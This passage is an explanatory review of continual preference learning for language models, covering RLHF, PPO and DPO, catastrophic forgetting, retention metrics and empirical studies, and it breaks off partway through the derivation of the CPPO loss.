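# Continual reinforcement learning from human feedback: CPPO, COPR and related methods

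## What is continual preference learning, and what does it replace?

Continual preference learning, also called continual alignment, is the training of a language model on human preferences that arrive in batches over time. A developer collects comparisons between answers, trains the model on them, and some months later collects more. The new comparisons may cover new subjects or a new kind of work, or they may come from asking the same questions of people who now want different answers. The goal is to learn from each new collection without damaging what the model learned from the earlier ones or training on all of them again. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places continual preference learning last of three stages at which a language model may need updating, after continual pre-training on raw text and continual fine-tuning on instructions.

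Most methods in the field modify PPO (proximal policy optimization) or DPO (direct preference optimization), two standard algorithms that developers normally run on one fixed set of comparisons.

### Learning from one preference dataset

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person liked better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which a model that has already had some supervised training writes both answers and a human labeller picks one. Developers like comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good one.

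A choice between two answers is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

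where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. DPO depends on that fact.

A reward model is a neural network fitted to this formula. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

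In classic RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) the reward model then steers the language model itself. The literature calls that model the policy, $\pi_\theta$, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

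The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. KL divergence measures the distance between the two models, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

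This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy chooses B 64% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it chooses B 83% of the time. For a language model, $Z(x)$ takes far too much computation because it is a sum over every possible answer. Practitioners therefore either approach the optimum by trial and error, with PPO, or rearrange the formula, with DPO.

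Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, well before its use on chatbots. In RLHF the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm estimates for each step an advantage $A$, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. It then makes the good steps likelier and the bad ones rarer. Taking several such training steps on one batch of answers can throw the policy a long way off, so PPO watches the ratio $\rho$ between a step's new probability and its probability before the update, and maximises

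$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. Once a good step has become 20% likelier than before, making it likelier still earns nothing. The minimum keeps the clipping one-sided: a change that has made matters worse still counts in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty reached 0.74, and training with no limit at all came out at −0.39.

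PPO's clipping keeps the policy close to the version from a moment earlier, and the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model on the current prompts. Neither includes a term for earlier datasets.

DPO skips the reward model. Taking logarithms in the closed-form solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

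The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and the troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What is left is a formula for the labeller's choice that contains only the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues fit it directly, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

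Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large when the policy, measured against the reference model, ranks the pair incorrectly, and it shrinks as the ranking is corrected. It never reaches zero, because widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the loss further. This becomes a problem when a method repeatedly trains on the same old pairs.

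### When the datasets arrive in sequence

The case for continual training starts from the observation that what people want from a model can change. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, the paper that adapts PPO to sequences, give the example of COVID-19: official policy and public attitudes moved a good deal between the first infections and herd immunity, and an assistant trained at the start would have been out of step by the end. They state the problem as follows. There are tasks $1, \dots, T$, each with its own preference dataset and its own prompts $S_t$. The first policy, $\pi_0$, is a model with supervised fine-tuning only. For task $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ starts from $\pi_{t-1}$ and trains against a reward model $r_t$ learned from the $t$-th preference dataset. The aim is a single policy that does well on all of them:

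$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S_t,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_t(x,y)\big].$$

When the last task arrives, however, the full datasets of the earlier tasks are generally no longer to hand. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, a later paper with the same first author that uses earlier policies as constraints on new training, build that restriction into their version of the problem. They also write down what each step would ideally produce. It is the closed-form optimum again, with the previous policy in the role of the reference model:

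$$\pi_t^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose training hit this optimum exactly at every step, and every reward applied to every prompt. Substituting each line into the next would then give

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

and the first task's reward would carry as much weight as the last one's. On paper, then, training on one dataset after another loses nothing.

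Real training falls short of this because a neural network stores everything in one shared set of parameters and is trained only on the current prompts. Steps that improve its answers to new prompts also shift its answers to old ones, and nothing in the new data corrects the shift. This effect is much older than language models. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network trained on task A and then on task B abruptly loses its ability to do A, because training on B changes the weights that A relied on. In the paper's tests, a single network trained in the ordinary way on a series of Atari games never learned to play more than one game at a time.

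Freezing a model's parameters prevents forgetting but also prevents learning. Textbooks call this the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability means retaining old learning and plasticity means being able to learn new things. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a trade-off in which too much of either impairs the other. Every method for continual preference learning has to balance the two, and much of the difference between methods lies in how they choose that balance.

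How hard the choice is depends on which preferences follow which. Some of the best evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They collected one dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer and another about avoiding harm. A reward model trained only on the first did significantly worse than chance on the second, and the reverse was also true. Mixing the two datasets largely fixed this, especially in large models. But large reward models trained on a mixture of summarization and helpful-and-harmless data did as well on each as models trained on that one alone, so preferences conflict in some cases but not others. Bai and colleagues could mix their data because they had all of it at once, which isn't possible for a developer who gets the datasets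 one at a time.

### Retraining on everything

Continual preference learning aims to replace iterated RLHF, which Bai and colleagues ran on a roughly weekly cycle. They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers chat with it and compare its answers. They then added the new comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models on the combined data, trained new policies against those reward models, and repeated the process. They called the procedure "online", but cautioned that this was an unusual use of the word because each round trained a new model instead of continuing to train the old one. Because RLHF tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, they also deployed several snapshots at once to keep the incoming data varied.

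In a controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model whose training data included the weekly rounds. The team trained one 52-billion-parameter model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. They trained another on the same number, drawn in equal parts from the original data, from answers picked out by early reward models, and from the weekly rounds. Both models were trained only for helpfulness, with all other settings identical.

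Bai and colleagues used this procedure to improve their reward models, not to track changing preferences. They had noticed that the models became unreliable at high scores, having been trained on few very good answers, and a better policy could supply more of those. The CPPO paper nonetheless presents the procedure as the existing answer to changing preferences, and *COPR* (2024), the preprint of the later COPR paper, treats it as the upper bound for continual methods. It is a reasonable upper bound for remembering old tasks, since the retrained model is trained on all the data. It is a weaker standard for keeping up with change, because nothing in the procedure marks an old comparison as out of date.

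Three objections to retraining recur, and they are not equally strong.

The most common objection to iterated RLHF is its cost. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, calls it effective but expensive and slow. Each round repeats the reward modelling and reinforcement learning on a growing dataset. A continual method that learns from new comparisons avoids this repeated computation, but it still has the expense of human labels on new answers.

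The second objection to retraining is privacy, because the developer has to keep every old comparison, including whatever users typed into the prompts. This is a constraint for some developers, but it applies to any method that stores old examples, even a few. COPR keeps a small sample of old data (5% in its main experiments), so it reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it.

Full retraining is impossible without the original data. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who adapt an openly released model like Vicuna to a special field, such as video games, without access to the data behind it. These developers have the finished policy but nothing else from the earlier stages. For them, the alternative to a continual method is plain further training on the new data, which is much easier to outperform than full retraining.

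### Tools borrowed from older research

Continual learning was a field of its own long before RLHF, and the preference methods take most of their parts from it.

In experience replay, the simplest approach, the developer keeps a small sample of old data and mixes it into each new round. Wang and colleagues note that a larger sample represents the old data better but needs proportionally more storage, and that the privacy problem remains.

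A second family of methods leaves the data behind and protects the parameters. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

Here $\theta^*_i$ is the value parameter $i$ had after the old task, and $F_i$, taken from a statistic called the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each parameter to its old value and is stiffer for parameters that matter more. The stiffness needs to vary, because when they gave every parameter the same spring in a series of handwritten-digit tasks, the network kept much more of the first task but could not properly learn the second. The experimenter has to choose the factor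 $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one.

*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) introduced MAS, which has the same form as EWC but measures importance differently. It uses how strongly the network's output changes when a parameter changes, so it needs only unlabelled inputs, whereas EWC uses the loss, which requires the right answers. MAS also adds each task's importance scores to a running total and needs no separate penalty per task (*Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory*, 2024). CPPO applies MAS to its reward model.

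Distillation preserves the policy's behaviour while leaving its parameters free to change. The developer keeps the old policy, or a record of its outputs, and penalises the new policy for giving different probabilities to answers. In the form that Zhang and colleagues take as their starting point, the policy maximises its reward on the new prompts minus its KL divergence from $\pi_{t-1}$ on the old ones. Ordinary RLHF has a very similar KL penalty, but applies it to the new prompts, where the policy is supposed to change, rather than to the old ones, where it should stay the same. Distillation therefore requires the developer to have the old prompts, or a fair substitute, even if the comparisons are gone.

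### New subjects or new tasks

Experiments in this field use two kinds of sequence. In a domain-incremental sequence, the task stays the same and the subject matter changes. In the CPPO experiments, for example, a model summarizes Reddit posts about relationships and then posts about books, travel, cooking and other subjects. In a task-incremental sequence, the task changes. COPR's main benchmark goes from answering questions to summarizing posts to writing positive endings for film reviews.

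The terms "task-incremental" and "domain-incremental" come from image classification, where they had stricter meanings. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) defines task-incremental learning as the case where the model is always told which task it is performing at test time, and domain-incremental learning as the case where it is not. The distinction is less clear for language models because the prompt can itself indicate the task. For example, half a film review makes the task fairly clear without a label.

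The looser distinction is still useful because the two kinds of sequence are hard for different parts of the system. When only the subject changes, much of what made a summary good before still applies, and a single reward model can transfer it to the new subject. A new task may have a standard of quality unrelated to the old one. Results on one kind of sequence are therefore poor evidence about the other.

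### Measuring what a model keeps

Researchers test the policy on every task seen so far after each stage of training. Classification studies record accuracy. Preference studies usually record a score between 0 and 1 from a judge model, a separate preference model used only for grading, but still call it "accuracy". Wang and colleagues define four common summary figures. An invented example with three tasks shows how they work.

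| After training on | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The score on task $j$ after training on task $k$ is $a_{k,j}$, and each row of the table gives the scores for one value of $k$.

Average accuracy (AA) is the mean of the latest row:

$$AA_3 = \frac{0.74 + 0.77 + 0.82}{3} = 0.777.$$

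Average incremental accuracy (AIA) is the mean of the AA values at every stage so far. After the first task AA was 0.80 and after the second it was $(0.76 + 0.78)/2 = 0.77$, so

$$AIA_3 = \frac{0.80 + 0.77 + 0.777}{3} = 0.782.$$

AIA measures performance throughout the task sequence, while AA measures it only at the end. In a three-task sequence, task 1 counts three times toward AIA and task 3 only once, so starting with a high-scoring task raises AIA.

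Backward transfer (BWT) compares each old task's latest score with its score just after the model learned it, $a_{k,j} - a_{j,j}$, and averages over the old tasks:

$$BWT_3 = \frac{(0.74 - 0.80) + (0.77 - 0.78)}{2} = -0.035.$$

A negative value means forgetting. A positive one means that later training helped the earlier tasks, which does happen.

The forgetting measure (FM) compares the latest score with the best the model ever had on that task before the latest round of training:

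$$FM_3 = \frac{(0.80 - 0.74) + (0.78 - 0.77)}{2} = 0.035.$$

Here, FM is BWT with the sign reversed because neither old task's score ever rose above its first value. If task 1's score had risen to 0.83 after the second round before dropping to 0.74, BWT would still be −0.035, but FM would be 0.05.

BWT and FM can make a model that learns little look good, so they need to be read alongside AA. For example, a policy that scores 0.60 on every task at every stage shows no forgetting, but it performs worse throughout than the one in the table. Wang and colleagues also describe intransigence, the gap between a new task's score under joint training on all the data and its score in the sequence, which would identify such a model directly. Zhang and colleagues do not include it among the four metrics they adopt for COPR.

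All four figures also depend on the old tests staying valid. Suppose people have changed their minds about the prompts in task 1, and the policy has followed them. The judge model still grades by the old preferences, so the score on task 1 drops, and the drop counts as forgetting in BWT. Chen and colleagues argue that continual alignment has to reweigh old preferences that compete with new ones, rather than treat all past learning as equally reusable. Because the score drops whenever an old preference fades, it can't be used to distinguish a policy that reweighed its preferences well from one that forgot them.

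## How much do models forget earlier preferences when nothing protects them?

How much a model forgets depends on which preferences it learns and in what order. A model trained on one preference dataset and then another, with no safeguard, can lose two-thirds of its gains on the first, lose none of them, or keep improving on the first dataset.

The most direct evidence concerns DPO. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, trained it on one objective and then on a second, and tested it on both after each stage. Apart from DPO's own pull toward its reference model (here, the model as it stood when the stage began), nothing in the second stage protected the first. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a frozen network, which came to about 1% of the model's parameters. Each stage made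 one pass over at most 9,000 preference pairs. They did this with four datasets, in both orders:

- HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data described earlier, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives. Fewer than 1% of the prompts overlap, and no pair has opposite labels in the two sets.
- HelpSteer2, with verbosity and coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness again. Many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer, which makes the difference easy to learn.
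- UltraFeedback, with instruction following and honesty, two qualities that tend to go together.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the model on held-out pairs of answers without having it write any of its own. For each pair, they computed the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, with the original Llama as the reference model. This margin measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the original Llama does. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The original model scores 50% by definition, and a score of 66% means that training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one in about two-thirds of the pairs, though the model may still give the rejected answer the higher probability in many of them.

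| Dataset | Order of training | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 1 | Second objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 51.2% | 59.8% |
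| HelpSteer2 | coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 45.3% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 73.5% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 51.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 87.9% |

In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training reduced helpfulness from 66.1% to 55.4%, undoing two-thirds of the 16-point gain from helpfulness training. When helpfulness was trained second, harmlessness fell from 67.0% to 61.4%, losing a third of its gain. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed near 96% through helpfulness training. In UltraFeedback, performance on the earlier objective rose slightly in both training orders.

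Whether the first stage of training helps or hurts the second objective partly explains how much the model later forgets. In HH-RLHF, training on either objective alone pushed the other below 50%, much as Bai and colleagues had found with reward models. In UltraFeedback, training on either one raised the other to about 85%. A developer can therefore get a rough forecast before the second stage by testing the current model on the new preferences. But in PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training raised harmlessness to 73.5%, and the harmlessness training that followed still lowered helpfulness by ten points.

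The order made much less difference to where the model ended up. In PKU-SafeRLHF, backward transfer was −9.9 points in one order and +0.3 in the other, but both final models scored 95 to 96% on harmlessness and 57 to 59% on helpfulness. Average accuracy at the end differed between orders by about two points at most in all four datasets. The fall in helpfulness from 67.3% may therefore reflect competition between helpfulness and harmlessness rather than forgetting. Perhaps a model of this size, trained this way, scores about 58% on helpfulness whenever it has also learned PKU's harmlessness. A model trained on both datasets at once would help settle the question, but the study didn't include one.

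### Which pairs change

An average margin can hide forgetting. When harmlessness training cut helpfulness accuracy by ten points in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23. Fewer pairs had a positive margin, so a smaller group with large margins probably raised the average.

Bhandari and colleagues therefore also followed individual pairs. They sorted the test pairs for the earlier objective by how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer after stage 1, split them into four equal groups, and measured how each group changed in stage 2. They scored answers by average log-probability per token, which stops long answers from dominating, and left the original model out of the comparison.

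When helpfulness was trained first on HH-RLHF, the quarter of pairs with the largest margins lost 0.093 on average, while the quarter with the smallest lost nothing. On UltraFeedback, the top quarter gained the most, by 0.81 for instruction following and 1.03 for honesty, compared with 0.11 and 0.02 in the bottom quarter. The HH-RLHF pattern may be partly due to chance, because pairs picked for large margins at one checkpoint include some that were large by luck, and these tend to shrink by the next. The UltraFeedback pattern runs against that tendency, so it is stronger evidence.

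The per-token measure also sometimes conflicts with the accuracy figures. Verbosity accuracy fell by six points after coherence training, but 61% of the verbosity pairs improved per token. Helpfulness accuracy in PKU-SafeRLHF fell by ten points, but the pairs split almost evenly between improving and getting worse. HH-RLHF is the only dataset where both measures clearly show a loss, though when harmlessness came first, the per-token loss was small and 47.5% of the pairs improved.

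### Do the two objectives pull against each other?

Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of the new and old objectives were, on average, nearly at right angles in stage 2. At several moments in that stage, they measured the cosine between the gradient of the current batch and the gradient of the old objective on a fixed batch. A cosine of −1 would mean that training on the new objective directly undid the old one, while 0 would mean that a small step on one leaves the other unchanged. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 across all eight runs.

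They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses, and suggest gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of old data instead. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The cosine was about equally close to zero in UltraFeedback, where the earlier objective gained, and in HH-RLHF, where it lost, so it does not distinguish the two outcomes. Noise in small-batch gradients also pushes any measured cosine toward zero, and slight opposition can add up over the 281 steps of an HH-RLHF stage.

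A second diagnostic, on the adapters, gives even weaker evidence. It found that stage 2 moved the adapter at right angles to its stage 1 position. But half of a LoRA adapter's matrices start at random values. Under the default settings of the software library used here, those values alone give an adapter of this shape a length of about 48.9 before any training, and the trained stage 1 adapters measured 48.8 to 49.4. The diagnostic therefore mostly compared the stage 2 change with random starting values, and two such directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

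The accuracy results are more reliable. With 1,000 test pairs, sampling error is about 1.5 points, and the larger drops are well above that. But each order was run only once, with one random seed, on one model. There were also only two stages, so we can't tell whether losses would accumulate over ten. The tests scored only fixed answers, and a model can shift probability between two answers that it would almost never produce, so we don't know whether anyone would notice a difference in what the model writes.

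### Losses outside the preference data

DPO can also damage abilities unrelated to earlier preferences, such as maths or coding. This damage is usually called the alignment tax, and it depends partly on which preference pairs are used. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, divided a preference dataset into four groups by how unevenly the model rated the two answers in each pair before DPO. Training on the group with the most even ratings lowered general ability by 0.08 points, while training on the group with the least even ratings lowered it by 0.84. Pairs whose answers differed greatly in length also tended to do more damage.

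*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of such side effects. It compares nearly 30 published models with their versions from before a stage of post-training, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It measures forgetting as the share of questions that a model got right before that stage and wrong after it, because a model's average score can stay level while it loses some facts and learns others.

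Guessing inflates that count. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions, both before and after, will go from right to wrong on 19% of them without forgetting anything. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the flips that chance would produce,

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1 - a_{\mathrm{post}}\big),$$

where $a_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after and $k$ is the number of options.

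The remaining forgetting was mostly low to moderate, though losses were larger on questions about culture and general knowledge, and there were sizeable gains in maths and logic. Research on continual learning had led people to expect much more forgetting. Some of the apparent loss came from a change in how models responded. For example, one model specialised for code would answer a question about American presidents and then go on to write a program, which made its answer hard to extract.

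These were finished commercial and research models, and their developers had good reason to choose data that preserved general ability. Models trained on a broad mix of data tended to forget less than those trained narrowly on code. The survey is good evidence that post-training need not be destructive, but it didn't measure preferences, and it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains on one narrow dataset after another.

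### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while PPO trains on answers the policy has just generated (on-policy training). Several groups have found that on-policy training alone prevents a good deal of forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Their reinforcement learning method was GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and scores them against one another. They used a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping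 earlier abilities. When models from both methods did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost a lot.

Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training finds one near the starting point. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that B and C are both correct. If reinforcement learning simply discards the A's and keeps the correct samples, the model ends up answering B 75% of the time and C 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, which here is 0.92. Training on an SFT dataset in which every example answers C produces an equally correct policy, but its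 KL divergence from the original is 2.30.

A toy experiment tested whether KL divergence governs forgetting by training a small network to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity. The KL divergence between the old and new network, measured on the new task, predicted how much the network forgot about an unrelated task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. In the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. When the SFT labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's outputs while still being correct, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from which solution the model learns, and supervised training can have the same advantage with the right examples.

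Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and makes bad answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a preference-training loss much like DPO's but without a reference model. SimPO also makes bad answers less likely, but they trained it on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers that the model hadn't written. Models trained with SimPO forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. A method that rewarded the model's own correct answers and ignored the bad ones gave results similar to GRPO's.

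In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same view of on-policy data. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, SFT gained 11 points and lost 38 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 15 and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests. SFT also avoided most of the forgetting when the model wrote fresh answers once per pass over the data and was trained on the correct ones. They were less convinced that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. In their experiments the correlation between the two was 0.52, and of two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting.

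Chen and colleagues also measured how often a model's chat answers beat GPT-4's, which was their closest equivalent to a preference test. Llama's win rate started at 41.6%. After the general-knowledge training, it fell to 11.6% with SFT but only to 41.2% with GRPO. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, it fell to zero. This suggests that the model had begun to answer everything in the format of the puzzles, which is a cruder failure than a change in preferences.

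### The reply from longer sequences

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because some used datasets several years older than the model, which may have been in its pre-training data and so been easy to retain. They trained Qwen3-VL models in sequence on five recent tasks that combine images with text, covering medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model are below (GSPO is a later variant of GRPO).

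| Method | Mean accuracy just after learning each task | Mean accuracy after the last task | Average loss per earlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 points |

The title is fair, since a loss of 14 to 18 points per task is serious. But the models trained by reinforcement learning lost roughly half to two-thirds as much as the SFT model, and results were similar for the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The two papers disagree more about how large the remaining problem is than about which method forgets less.

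They do disagree about KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that these can stand in for the old prompts only if the two sets are alike. Adding the usual KL penalty to GRPO made their models learn the new tasks less well without reliably improving the final score. They also prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{old}}},$$

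where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{old}}$ the average divergence per token on old prompts. The guarantee is loose. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens it rules nothing out unless the divergence per token is below 0.002. Still, it identifies the right quantity to control, and distillation on old prompts, described in the previous section, does control it. When Luo and colleagues instead penalised changes to the parameters that had moved most during earlier tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 67.3%.

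*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from its settings. Researchers normally pick the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task. In one tool-use experiment, lowering both reduced the new-task score by 1 point but preserved 9 points of older ability. For the general-knowledge training that had done Llama so much damage, the paper reports SFT settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of older ability. Tuning worked less well on bar-exam questions, where the best SFT compromise still lost 10 points of older ability, compared with 5 for a method that trains on the model's own answers.

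### From right answers to preferences

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and it applies only partly to preference data. The SimPO result suggests that models trained with DPO on fixed pairs will forget more than those trained with PPO, as SFT models do. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one chemistry dataset, and SimPO's loss lacks the reference model that DPO uses. None of these studies compares PPO and DPO on the same sequence of preference datasets.

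PPO's advantage may also be smaller in RLHF than in these experiments, where the reward came from a simple correctness check. The reward model in RLHF learns from fixed comparisons, so on-policy training doesn't protect it from forgetting. If it forgets the preferences from task 1, the policy will still learn to maximize its scores. The argument about nearby solutions also helps little when no nearby solution satisfies both the old and new preferences. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget once the new target was far enough from anything the model already did.

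Joshi and colleagues list DPO and reward-model training among the cases where the effect of training settings still needs to be examined. Bhandari and colleagues used the same learning rate for every objective, so a lower rate in the second stage might have preserved more of the helpfulness learned from HH-RLHF with little loss on the new objective. Tuning might also reduce forgetting in the baseline for any method meant to prevent it. Plain sequential training is a fair baseline only if someone has tuned it to retain old preferences as well as to learn new ones.

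## How does CPPO decide what to learn and what to keep?

CPPO (continual proximal policy optimization) adds a penalty to PPO for changing the probabilities the policy gave to answers at the end of the previous task. It also gives each answer a weight α, which sets how strongly the policy learns from the answer, and a weight β, which sets how strongly the penalty applies to it. Zhang and colleagues base both weights on the answer's reward and how likely the policy was to write it.

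### From distillation to the CPPO loss

The derivation starts from the distillation objective described earlier:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S_t,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_t(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S_{t-1}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues want both halves to be more selective. Developers usually generate text with methods that favour likely answers, so they argue that training should concentrate on the rewards of those answers. They also see no reason to preserve everything the previous policy did, since some of its answers were bad. Their idealised objective is

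$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_1}\big[r_t(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_2}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}\big)\big].$$

$D_1$ contains the current policy's high-probability answers to new prompts, and $D_2$ contains the previous policy's high-reward answers to old prompts. In both cases, "high" means more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean.

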